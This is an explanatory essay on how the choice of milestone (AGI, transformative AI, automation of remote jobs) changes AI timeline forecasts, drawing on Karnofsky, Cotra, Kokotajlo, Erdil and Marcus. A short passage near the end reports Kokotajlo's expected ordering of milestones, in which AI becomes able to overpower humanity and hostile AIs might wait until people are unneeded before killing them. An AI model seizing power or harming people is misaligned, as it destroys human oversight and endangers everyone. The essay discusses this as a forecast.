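# How the choice of milestone changes forecasts of transformative AI

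## The charge, and how a definition changes a probability

A forecast of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gives a date or a probability for a defined event, called the milestone. Common milestones include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability; transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution; the automation of jobs that people can do remotely; and the automation of AI research. A forecaster's median date is the year by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached.

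*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, covers five groups, from company leaders to professional-grade forecasters, and finds that all five shortened their estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. The company leaders spoke of two to five years. Critics charge that the forecast dates are close partly because forecasters choose or redefine their targets so that arrival within a few years looks more likely than it would under a strict standard of human-level generality.

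We cannot settle that complaint from a date alone, without knowing which milestone the forecaster meant. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will arrive and the economist is predicting when it will affect the economy.

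The problem has grown as AI systems have improved. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points to serious people who claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. AI's abilities are uneven, strong in some areas and weak in others, so it can meet different definitions of AGI at widely separated dates. If it had advanced smoothly, from something like a preschooler to something like a PhD graduate, it might have met them all at about the same time.

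### What makes a milestone strict or weak

One milestone is stricter than another if meeting the first guarantees meeting the second, but not the reverse. A definition can be stricter or looser along at least seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Weaker wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One field, such as AI research | All cognitive tasks, or all tasks |
| Share of those tasks | Most | Virtually all, or every one |
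| Human comparison | A typical person | The best expert in each field |
| Reliability | Succeeds often enough to be useful | As dependable as a competent person |
| Cost | At any price | Cheaper than a human worker |
| Physical work | Left out | Included |
| Stage | The capability exists | People use it widely, or society has changed |

Small differences in a definition's wording can change which systems meet it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but as Sarma and colleagues remark, the phrase leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". Definitions also differ in which humans they compare machines with. Among the eight that Sarma and colleagues collect, one uses a typical human, another a well-educated adult, and a third the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the largest survey of AI researchers,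 as Toby Ord quotes it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, machines must do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The 80,000 Hours review paraphrases this as better *or* more cheaply, which would include machines that are cheaper than human workers but do worse work.

Definitions seldom include reliability. An exception is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, which requires a flexible, general intelligence at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a human being.

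Some definitions can't be ranked by strictness, so nobody can say in advance which should be met first. For example, 80,000 Hours calls the AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus too stringent, because it includes general robotic ability, and also not stringent enough, because it leaves out long-running independent work and new scientific insight. A system could pass it without being able to do most remote jobs, or do those jobs and fail on the robotics. Marcus makes a similar point about economic definitions, arguing that separate specialised programs might replace every job one at a time without any of them being general.

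Sarma and colleagues supply a three-stage framework for the last row of the table. Capability existence is the first time a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is the point at which widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability. Societal transformation onset is when AI begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and at significant scale. The stages can be far apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They caution against assuming the same for AI, because software spreads almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

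### The nesting rule

If milestone A is stricter than milestone B, so that meeting A guarantees that B has been met, then B is at least as probable as A by any given date. Every future in which A has arrived by 2030 is also one in which B has, and there may be others in which only B has. A forecaster who gives A the higher probability has therefore made a mistake, whatever the evidence about AI.

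How far apart the two probabilities lie depends on a second judgement:

P(strict by 2030) = P(weak by 2030) × P(strict by 2030, given weak by 2030)

Suppose two forecasters agree that a weak milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The first thinks that if it does, the strict milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 too, so her probability for the strict milestone is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The second puts that conditional chance at 20%, so his probability is 10%. Their forecasts for the strict milestone differ by a factor of four even though they agree about the weak one.

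The two forecasts differ largely because of the lag, the time between the weaker milestone and the stricter one. If forecasters knew the lag was exactly two years, the chance of reaching the strict milestone by 2030 would equal the chance of reaching the weak one by 2028. When the lag is uncertain, the chance also depends on how early in the period the weak milestone is likely to come. A three-year lag still allows the strict milestone by 2030 if the weak one arrives in 2026, but not if it arrives in 2029.

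The forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that much of the current disagreement over AI risk comes down to how quickly AGI would transform the real world. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suspects that many people who worry little about extinction combine very short forecasts for AGI with very long ones for that transformation. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fastest view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. Even on a view that counts as slow in this debate, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years. She thinks most sceptics expect research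 to speed up only modestly, or just to maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

Her thought experiment holds the first date constant for clarity. She concedes in a note that someone who expects slow change after automated science probably also expects automated science itself to come later. So the two factors in the equation tend to be correlated. A sceptic may put the weak milestone at 30% and the conditional chance at 20%, which multiply to 6%.

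### Selection, redefinition and substitution

The charge against short forecasts comes in three forms, which need different evidence.

Selection means picking a weak target. Cotra, who takes the risks of AI seriously, describes it most clearly in Planned Obsolescence. She writes that people with the very shortest timelines, of one or two years, are "disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder version" of AGI. She offers this as an observation and gives no count. One could test it by collecting the definitions behind short and long forecasts and checking whether those behind the short forecasts are weaker. A better test would ask the same people to forecast several milestones and compare the dates they give.

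Selection can also happen without any wish to make AI look close. Forecasting platforms need resolvable questions, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and so probably biases the platforms' dates early. The argument is sound where the narrow question is a weaker version of the broad one. It is less convincing for questions like the one on Metaculus, whose robotics requirement pushes the date later.

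There are good reasons to choose one milestone over another. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a milestone should track something people care about, be easy to forecast, and perhaps depend only on the properties of the AI. These aims can conflict, because people usually care about effects on the world, which depend on more than the AI's properties. In the Forethought essay, Ord chooses the point of civilisational change as his threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be disrupted. A company security team might reasonably want an earlier and narrower threshold.

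Redefinition means weakening a target over time while keeping its name. Marcus makes the most direct accusation of it. He describes "mission creep" since 2023 and sorts it into four moves: defining AGI by economically valuable work, defining it by profits, declaring victory by fitting the definition to existing systems, and writing about AGI with no definition at all. Proving redefinition requires an earlier text and a later, weaker one from the same person or organisation. Marcus's first example contrasts OpenAI's phrase of February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with the economic wording of its charter. But the charter wording dates from 2018, so it cannot show that the company weakened its definition after 2023, though it may well be a poorer definition of general intelligence, as he argues.

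Marcus has a better case against Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who claimed in October 2023 that AGI was already here. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and Ernest Davis write that even Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who is generally more optimistic than they are, agreed that the claim lowered the bar. A later essay, *AGI is Here*, lowers it openly. It declares that AI has crossed the threshold, but admits that the systems "aren't AGI the way we expected it" and proposes the label "minimum viable AGI". The essay's readers can see this qualification, but it is lost when someone repeats only the headline.

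Substitution is the most serious form because it can mislead even when every definition stays fixed. A speaker takes the date from a weak target and the stakes from a strict one. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how this happens. People think AGI is important because of its presumed impacts, but they have to define it by properties of the system, and the link between the two is tenuous. For instance, whether AI can do a medical researcher's work depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) accuses the companies of using tests of closed-ended questions to support their claims that AGI is near, and then promising cures for cancer. The institute calls such tests "poor proxies" for the promises.

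To establish substitution, a critic has to show a text that predicts the date of one condition but the consequences of another, without arguing that the second would soon follow the first. A forecaster who says that automated AI research will arrive in 2029, and gives reasons why it would bring far more capable systems within a year, has not made this substitution, though his argument may be wrong.

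### The mirror charge

Sceptics face the reverse complaint, that they choose strict targets to make AI look distant. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus disputes Legg's remark that some people now set the bar for AGI "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it". *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that a definition requiring everything any human can do requires what Einstein could do. The sceptic presents AGI as a human-level milestone, then calls it massively distant because current systems fall short of a level that almost no human reaches. This is substitution again, because the sceptic uses the name of the weak target with the date for the strict one.

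The dispute continued in September 2026. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, recounts that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The post criticizes Huang for never defining the term. It also criticizes Marcus, who had helped develop a published definition, for shifting the argument to ten requirements from a bet. Several of those requirements look closer to superintelligence.

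Marcus says his goalposts have not moved since May 2023, and the sentence he defends requires only something comparable to human intelligence. The mirror charge is stronger against his examples. The tests he and Davis proposed in 2023 ranged from following the plot of a film, which most people can do, to turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into symbolic form, which very few can. Although he labeled the proofs an upper bound, a forecast for passing all the tests would still be later than a forecast for passing only the easier ones, by the same nesting rule that applies to his opponents.

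### How much of the disagreement is about words

Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguous definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. Sarma and colleagues do not estimate how much of the disagreement is due to definitions.

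Their review also needs careful reading. The human researchers disclose that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while they gave direction, checked facts and revised. At least one error in a definition remains. The summary describes high-level machine intelligence, the survey milestone, as machines outperforming humans at every task. The chapter on methods attributes a much weaker definition to the same survey, "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which the review elsewhere credits to an older paper. The difference affects how to interpret the 69-year gap that the chapter reports between this milestone and the automation of all occupations.

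The conclusion itself has support from cases where the wording did not change. In 2023 Cotra and two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, answered an identical question about the automation of remote jobs, and Forethought reproduces their very different medians. A 2025 expert panel that Sarma and colleagues cite answered a narrower question, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

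## Transformative AI, defined by its effects

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whereas most milestones in AI forecasting describe what a machine can do. Karnofsky (2016) set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He had been asking which developments in history were the most significant, and whether anything in a given field could compare with them. He settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and defined transformative AI conceptually as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to one of them.

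Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI meets it by satisfying any one of three conditions:

- The science condition: AI systems can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- The jobs condition: AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of world wages.
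- The AI-centred technology condition: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The jobs condition doesn't mention effects, so AI would satisfy it as soon as the ability existed at the right price, even if no employer had used it yet. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Transformative AI* (plex, Yaakov T and Worley) contrasts the term with AGI and superintelligence because those refer to capabilities and this one to effects. That is true of the conceptual definition but not of the jobs condition. Karnofsky noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the conceptual one too. He used the detailed one where his forecast needed precision.

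### A less restrictive target

Karnofsky intended transformative AI to be, "for the most part, a less restrictive term" than superintelligence, AGI or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). He used HLMI in its older, weaker sense, which only requires a machine to match a typical person in most professions. He reasoned that a system fitting any of these descriptions could probably do most jobs, and so would satisfy the jobs condition. But a transformative system need not fit any of them. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did while lacking many human abilities.

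The words "for the most part" are needed because his definition of HLMI sets no limit on cost. A machine that could do the work of most professions, but at ten times a human wage, would count as HLMI but fail the jobs condition. The nesting rule, that a stricter milestone can't be more probable than a weaker one, therefore applies only approximately here.

Karnofsky relied on something like that rule in using expert opinion. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of HLMI. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within 20 years of his post. If HLMI is mostly the harder target, those answers suggest at least a similar chance for transformative AI. But he didn't put much weight on the survey, because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought.

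His own estimate was at least a 10% chance within 20 years, or by 2036. He called this figure moderately robust, and said he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He also wrote that the number of possible paths mattered to his view, since not all of them required AI to replicate most of what human brains do.

But Karnofsky's argument is mostly about general ability. Three technical advisers (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) had been drawing up a list of core open problems in AI. Karnofsky concluded from their work that progress on fairly few problems might bring AI to human level or beyond in many domains. That would make the science and jobs conditions more likely to be met. He gives no separate estimate for the narrower paths, such as surveillance, so readers can't tell how much of the 10% came from the permissive wording.

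### How "any of" raises a probability

When a definition offers several routes, the chance of meeting it is one minus the chance that every route fails. For three independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose each of the three routes has a 10% chance of succeeding by some date, and that success on one doesn't change the odds of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. This is slightly less than 30% because adding the three chances would count some futures more than once. If the definition required all three to succeed, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

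The routes to transformative AI are not independent, because the same advance could open several of them. Suppose a general breakthrough has a 20% chance of happening by the date in question. If it happens, each of three routes independently has a 50% chance of succeeding, and without it none can succeed. Each route still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5%. The extra routes add less than they would if they were fully independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

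| How the three 10% routes are related | At least one succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| All depend on one breakthrough, as above | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, it makes no difference whether the definition says "any" or "all". So how much a permissive definition changes a forecast depends on how the forecaster expects AI to develop. It matters a lot if they expect progress to come through many separate specialised systems, and very little if they expect a single general method to do everything at about the same time.

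Karnofsky seems to have been closer to the second position. He thought that an AI able to do most jobs would probably also far surpass humans in some domains, and so would be likely to meet one of the other conditions. His published figure is compatible with either position, because a total of 10% could come from three independent routes with a probability of about 3.5% each, or from three routes that always occur together with a probability of 10% each.

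### How large the change must be

The definition sets a high bar for AI's effects but requires little about the range of things AI can do. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He suspected that this was partly due to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", since people who use that phrase usually mean a much smaller change.

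To show how large a change the definition requires, Muehlhauser charted six measures across recorded history, taken from his earlier study of human well-being: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy people capture per day, a score for war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or social well-being. On the six measures, the transition that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. By that standard, an AI whose effect on the economy only matched that of electricity would not be transformative.

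This tightened the definition in practice by ruling out the casual reading. But Muehlhauser added a footnote that loosens the test in another way. He didn't necessarily expect the full impact to occur within the next few decades. He thought there was a decent chance that AI developments would have more or less "locked in" the impact by then, just as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had happened.

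The footnote can shift a date by decades. If the impact becomes inevitable 20 years before it is visible, a 10% chance that it is inevitable by 2036 is the same forecast as a 10% chance that it is visible by 2056. A forecast of inevitability is also very hard to check, just as an observer in 1810 could not have confirmed that the later growth was guaranteed. Karnofsky allowed for a delay between inevitable and visible impact before Muehlhauser did, since the science condition in his original definition required only that people "ultimately" credit the technology with the transition.

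### Three grades of transformation

The term took on more meanings as more people used it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects four definitions. Two refer to the industrial revolution, and a third requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". The fourth, from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This definition doesn't require any effect on society, so a system could satisfy it decades before satisfying Karnofsky's.

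Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three grades of transformative AI to clear up this confusion. All three require the potential for "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has. They differ in how broad and extreme the change is.

Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, the middle category, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI could also cause extreme changes in measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

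Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set a much lower bar for "transformative AI". Their model for it is electricity, which belongs to the kind of change that Muehlhauser had used to show what was too small. They call AI that meets Karnofsky's standard "radically transformative". Their levels are also looser than Karnofsky's conceptual definition because they depend on an AI's potential, so a technology could qualify before anyone had used it widely.

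Under Karnofsky's 2016 definition, AI surveillance counts as transformative only if it drives a transition like the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider it plausible that wider use of the AI capabilities of their own time could change policing and state power enough to reach their narrow grade. They also suggest that further scaling of language models could lead to their middle grade. Two people who agree about what AI can do today might therefore reasonably give very different forecasts, one claiming that transformative AI has already arrived in the middle-grade sense and the other putting it decades away in Karnofsky's sense.

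### Thresholds set on economic growth

Ajeya Cotra quantified the original idea. For a 2020 report to Open Philanthropy, she modeled when transformative AI would become affordable. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, based on estimates of how much the human brain does. Then she projected the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and how much developers would be willing to spend.

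In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy, which was then doubling about every 25 years, would double every two and a half. The tenfold increase is modeled on the Industrial Revolution, when annual growth in world output rose from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850.

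*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an Open Philanthropy report by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, gives her threshold as growth of roughly 20–30% a year. Her own version, a doubling every two and a half years, works out at 32% a year, while at 20% a year doubling takes 3.8 years. Both rates are far above any the world economy has reached, so either version is a tighter standard than the vague phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution".

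Her definition requires only that the AI could produce that growth if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. If governments banned it from most industries, it could still count as transformative while the economy went on growing at 3%.

A growth threshold is also narrower than the 2016 definition in one respect. An AI surveillance system that kept a government in power permanently could satisfy Karnofsky's third condition, but it would fail Cotra's test if it added nothing to world output. Her definition is not strictly harder to meet than his, although it is in most of the scenarios that economists study.

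Davidson himself asked whether advanced AI would cause explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. This is the most demanding of these targets because the growth has to actually happen. In a shorter account of the work, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the economy would be doubling only about every 50 years.

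Davidson's two accounts describe Cotra's forecast differently. In the full report, he says that she gives about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 to AI that drives growth of 20–30% a year. In the shorter one, he presents the 80% as her probability for human-level AI. These are separate milestones, and much of Davidson's investigation concerned how likely human-level AI is to lead to such growth. A reader who took 80% as the chance of human-level AI by 2100, and Davidson's minimum of 10% as the chance of explosive growth, would conclude that human-level AI has about a one-in-eight chance of leading to explosive growth. Using the 20% for human-level AI that Davidson had reached by a different method would make that chance one in two.

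### Whether selection or redefinition fits

Karnofsky chose a target that requires a narrower range of abilities than AGI, and he said that the variety of paths to it supported his probability. To that extent, the charge of selection is correct. But he had a reason unrelated to making AI look close. A foundation deciding where to give money needs to know whether civilisation might change, and it matters much less whether the machine resembles a human mind. His target is also harder to reach than AGI in one way, because a general intelligence that never left the laboratory would count as AGI but would not have transformed anything.

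The jobs condition is more open to criticism because it concerns when AI will have an ability, while the term "transformative AI" implies a change on the scale of an industrial revolution. Karnofsky says that such an ability would likely be enough for a major economic transformation, but he doesn't argue the point at length. Economists treat the connection as uncertain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity per task as separate quantities, so one could be large while another stayed small. Anyone who treats the date for the jobs condition as the date of the transformation assumes that all three will be large at once.

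The evidence for redefinition is mixed. In 2021, Karnofsky loosened the conceptual definition to AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". But *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* also concentrated on one kind of system, PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This is close to the science condition in his 2016 definition, without the alternative conditions. It requires a wider range of capabilities, since a single decisive technology could meet the old condition, but it doesn't require a transition to follow. Karnofsky put the chance of something like PASTA by 2036 at more than 10%, much the same as his 2016 figure for the broader target. If he had been weakening the definition to bring the date closer, we would expect the target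 to get easier or the probability to rise, and neither clearly happened.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone did lower the standard for the unqualified term "transformative AI", partly for a reason close to what critics suspect. They write that many people believe radical transformation is centuries away or impossible, so the milder notion gives more scholars an acceptable way to discuss extreme effects. But they published the old and new standards side by side under different names, and gave no dates for either. The risk is that later writers will take a near date for AI as transformative as electricity and pair it with the consequences of radical transformation.

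Cotra is the clearest example of a forecaster lowering the bar for transformative AI. About two years after writing most of her report, she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with the "somewhat lower bar" she now had in mind. She had been imagining a system that could do almost everything remote workers do. She now thought a system that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly lead to AI that could do the rest.

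The lower bar accounts for only part of the ten years. Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, and that deep learning had continued to improve with scale. A later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the report's errors mainly to algorithmic efficiency, which had improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% the report assumed. Underestimating that improvement would have made her dates too late under any definition.

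She was also still predicting the same effect, but she now thought a less capable AI could cause it. That is an empirical claim and could be wrong. She stated the change plainly and argued for it, but a chart showing only her two medians, 2050 and 2040, both labelled "transformative AI", would hide it.

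## Automating ninety-nine per cent of remote jobs

Cotra adopted a less demanding milestone and revised her evidence at the same time, so it's hard to separate the effects of these two changes on her forecast. Asking several forecasters about the same milestone gives a cleaner comparison. Habryka did this in 2023 in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue in which he asked three people in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years from then. Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, gave 13 years, and Erdil, at the research group Epoch, gave 40.

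This milestone is demanding because it covers senior roles and projects that last for months as well as routine office work. Habryka guessed that it was further off than what most people had in mind when asked about their "timelines". One sceptical reader pointed out that an AI would have to complete software projects that take a skilled person a week, and argued that language models lacked the long-term memory and exploratory way of working this requires. Kokotajlo agreed that AI needed progress on both, but expected it within one to three years.

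### Why the medians were so far apart

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same basic method. They estimated how much computation it would take to train a capable enough system, and when developers would have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation needed was a few factors of ten lower. Cotra expected developers to need bigger models or more engineering, because language models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and at coping with strange or hostile inputs. Useful products had also arrived later than she expected, and those of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021.

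Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed less than the nine-year gap between their medians suggests. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs within three or four years, while Kokotajlo gave about 50%. Both thought that companies could grow their training runs quickly for a few years by spending more on existing chips. After that, they expected progress to slow because growth would require new factories and data centres. A forecaster's median is therefore only a few years away if they think AI will probably reach the milestone just before the slowdown, but much later if they think it will probably do so just after.

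Erdil had a different objection. He gave a 50% chance that the kind of model the other two relied on captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong, he saw no clear path to AGI and assumed it would take a long time. He put a one-in-three chance on more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance on more than 175.

The three forecasters' medians differed by a factor of ten on the same question, so different stated milestones can't explain the gap. The forecasters disagreed about computation, engineering and how far to trust a model.

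### Cotra's suspicion about a "weaker endpoint"

Early in Habryka's dialogue, Cotra said she suspected that Kokotajlo generally wanted to focus on "a weaker endpoint" because of some sociological views she disagreed with. She said that answering the same question mostly removed this problem, though it was hard to remove completely. But she also counted him among the few people whose views in 2020 had clearly been more correct than hers.

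She never said what the sociological views were. Kokotajlo's reply covered her technical points and the slowness of AI companies, but not this remark, and nobody raised it again. The exchange shows that an informed colleague suspected him of preferring weak targets, but gives little indication of why he might.

Cotra was also moving towards a narrower target. She said that maybe she should just be "obsessed with forecasting" when AI could replace a machine-learning research engineer, and Kokotajlo agreed. They differed over how much such an AI would help at first. Kokotajlo thought his part of OpenAI could go about ten times faster with a remote AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra expected a tenfold speed-up only after companies had spent time fitting the systems into their work and improving them.

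In another part of the dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario ending with superintelligent AI in late 2026, and the three participants gave their probability of AGI by 2027 after each stage.

| Forecaster | Before the scenario | After stage 4: millions treat AI as a co-worker | After stage 5: AI does the AI research "by itself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Cotra | 20% | 75% | 87% |
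| Erdil | 6% | 30% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95%, which seemed odd given his long timelines, came from taking stage 5 to mean that AI was doing basically all the work of running an AI company. Cotra had taken it to mean that AI did the research while people managed it. Erdil said that if AI could automate the research but not the company's other tasks, he might raise his probability only a little above 30%, or not at all. The choice of reading could therefore change his answer by as much as 65 percentage points.

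Cotra and Erdil both expected AI to meet different definitions of AGI at different times, but Cotra thought it would meet all the plausible ones within a few years of each other. Her choice of definition would therefore move her forecast by a few years at most, whereas it could move the date by decades for a forecaster who expects long lags between them.

### A thousandfold increase in energy use

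Habryka also asked when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Unlike the question about remote jobs, which concerns what AI can do, this milestone requires an enormous physical change. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Even in its fastest periods of growth, world energy use has taken roughly 20 years to double, and at that rate the increase would take about 200 years. If energy use grew by 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive economic growth, it would still take 26 years.

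Kokotajlo accepted a reader's point that his forecast put the thousandfold increase in energy use only about four years after the automation of remote jobs. If the whole increase happened in those four years, energy use would have to grow more than fivefold every year. Erdil was especially doubtful about a thousandfold increase within 10 or 20 years. He distrusted arguments that led to "wild conclusions", and said this affected his answer on energy more than his answer on remote jobs. He also expected delays in using any new technology, and thought even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy.

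On the energy question, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about lag as well as capability. Kokotajlo expected AI to rebuild the physical economy very soon after it could do remote work, but Erdil didn't.

### The order Kokotajlo expected

The reader who noticed the four-year gap wondered what would take so long, if AI was going to advance as fast as Kokotajlo believed. He answered by separating four milestones, which he expected in this order:

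1. AI can do 99% of the tasks that people could do remotely in 2023.
2. AI is able to overpower humanity.
3. AI can do 99% of all the tasks of 2023, including physical ones.
4. AI actually does 99% of all those tasks.

He put remote work first because he thought an AI would need to be a fully working general agent, capable of difficult and original research, before it could overpower humanity, and such an agent could also do remote jobs. He expected the ability to overpower humanity to come before the ability to do all tasks, because a takeover probably wouldn't require robots that could do nearly all physical work. He put actual automation last because replacing people throughout the economy takes time. A takeover also wouldn't require that automation, although he thought hostile AIs might wait until they no longer needed people before killing them.

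His best guess was that the first three milestones would all arrive in the same year, possibly in the same month. If so, the date for automating remote work is less than a year earlier than the date for automating all work. A forecaster who thinks that capable robots will take another 20 years would give the two milestones very different dates.

The definitions establish only one part of this order, which is that AI can't be doing 99% of all tasks before it is able to. The rest depends on judgements about the world. Even the ability to do 99% of all tasks doesn't strictly guarantee the ability to do 99% of remote ones. If a third of all tasks were remote, and the 1% that AI couldn't do were all remote, it could do only 97% of remote tasks.

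### How the forecasts aged

Around the start of 2025, the participants reviewed the dialogue. Cotra's timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks that take people a few hours. But she had again overestimated how useful AI would be to people who weren't programmers. She had expected AI assistants to be able to book flights and shop for simple goods before AI could do coding tasks of more than an hour. She told Kokotajlo that if she had seen both these assistants and the faster progress, her timelines would have matched his.

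Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median for AGI. In a later comment, he judged that AI had roughly reached stage 4 of his scenario, a few months later than he had forecast.

Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30. In 2023 he had imagined AI companies earning around $30 billion a year each within ten years, and AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five. Another reviewer estimated that the revenue would take three years and the medal less than two. Erdil agreed that progress had been faster than he expected, particularly on revenue. He didn't shorten his forecast further, because AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks had improved at about the rate he expected.

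In his update, he gave a date for "the complete automation of remotable jobs", whereas the original question was when AI would be *able* to replace 99% of them. Nobody in the exchange remarked on the difference, but taken literally, the new milestone is stricter, so his date for the original one may have moved by more than ten years.

### What "remote" leaves out

The milestone excludes nurses, electricians and drivers. It also excludes partly remote jobs, such as that of a chemist who writes papers at home but runs experiments in a laboratory. Fixing the list of jobs in 2023 is a strength, because the target doesn't move as people invent new kinds of work. However, it's unclear whether an AI that did the work at ten times the price would count, because the question doesn't specify a maximum cost.

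Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, complains that leaving out physical work is a large concession. He is right if AGI is defined in a way like OpenAI's charter, which refers to economically valuable work and makes no exception for manual labour. Dropping physical jobs from that definition while keeping the name "AGI" weakens the target. Habryka's question avoids this problem because it states that the jobs are "fully remote". But he introduced it as one way of making "transformative AI" precise, and a forecaster who uses it this way has to argue that automating remote work would transform the world.

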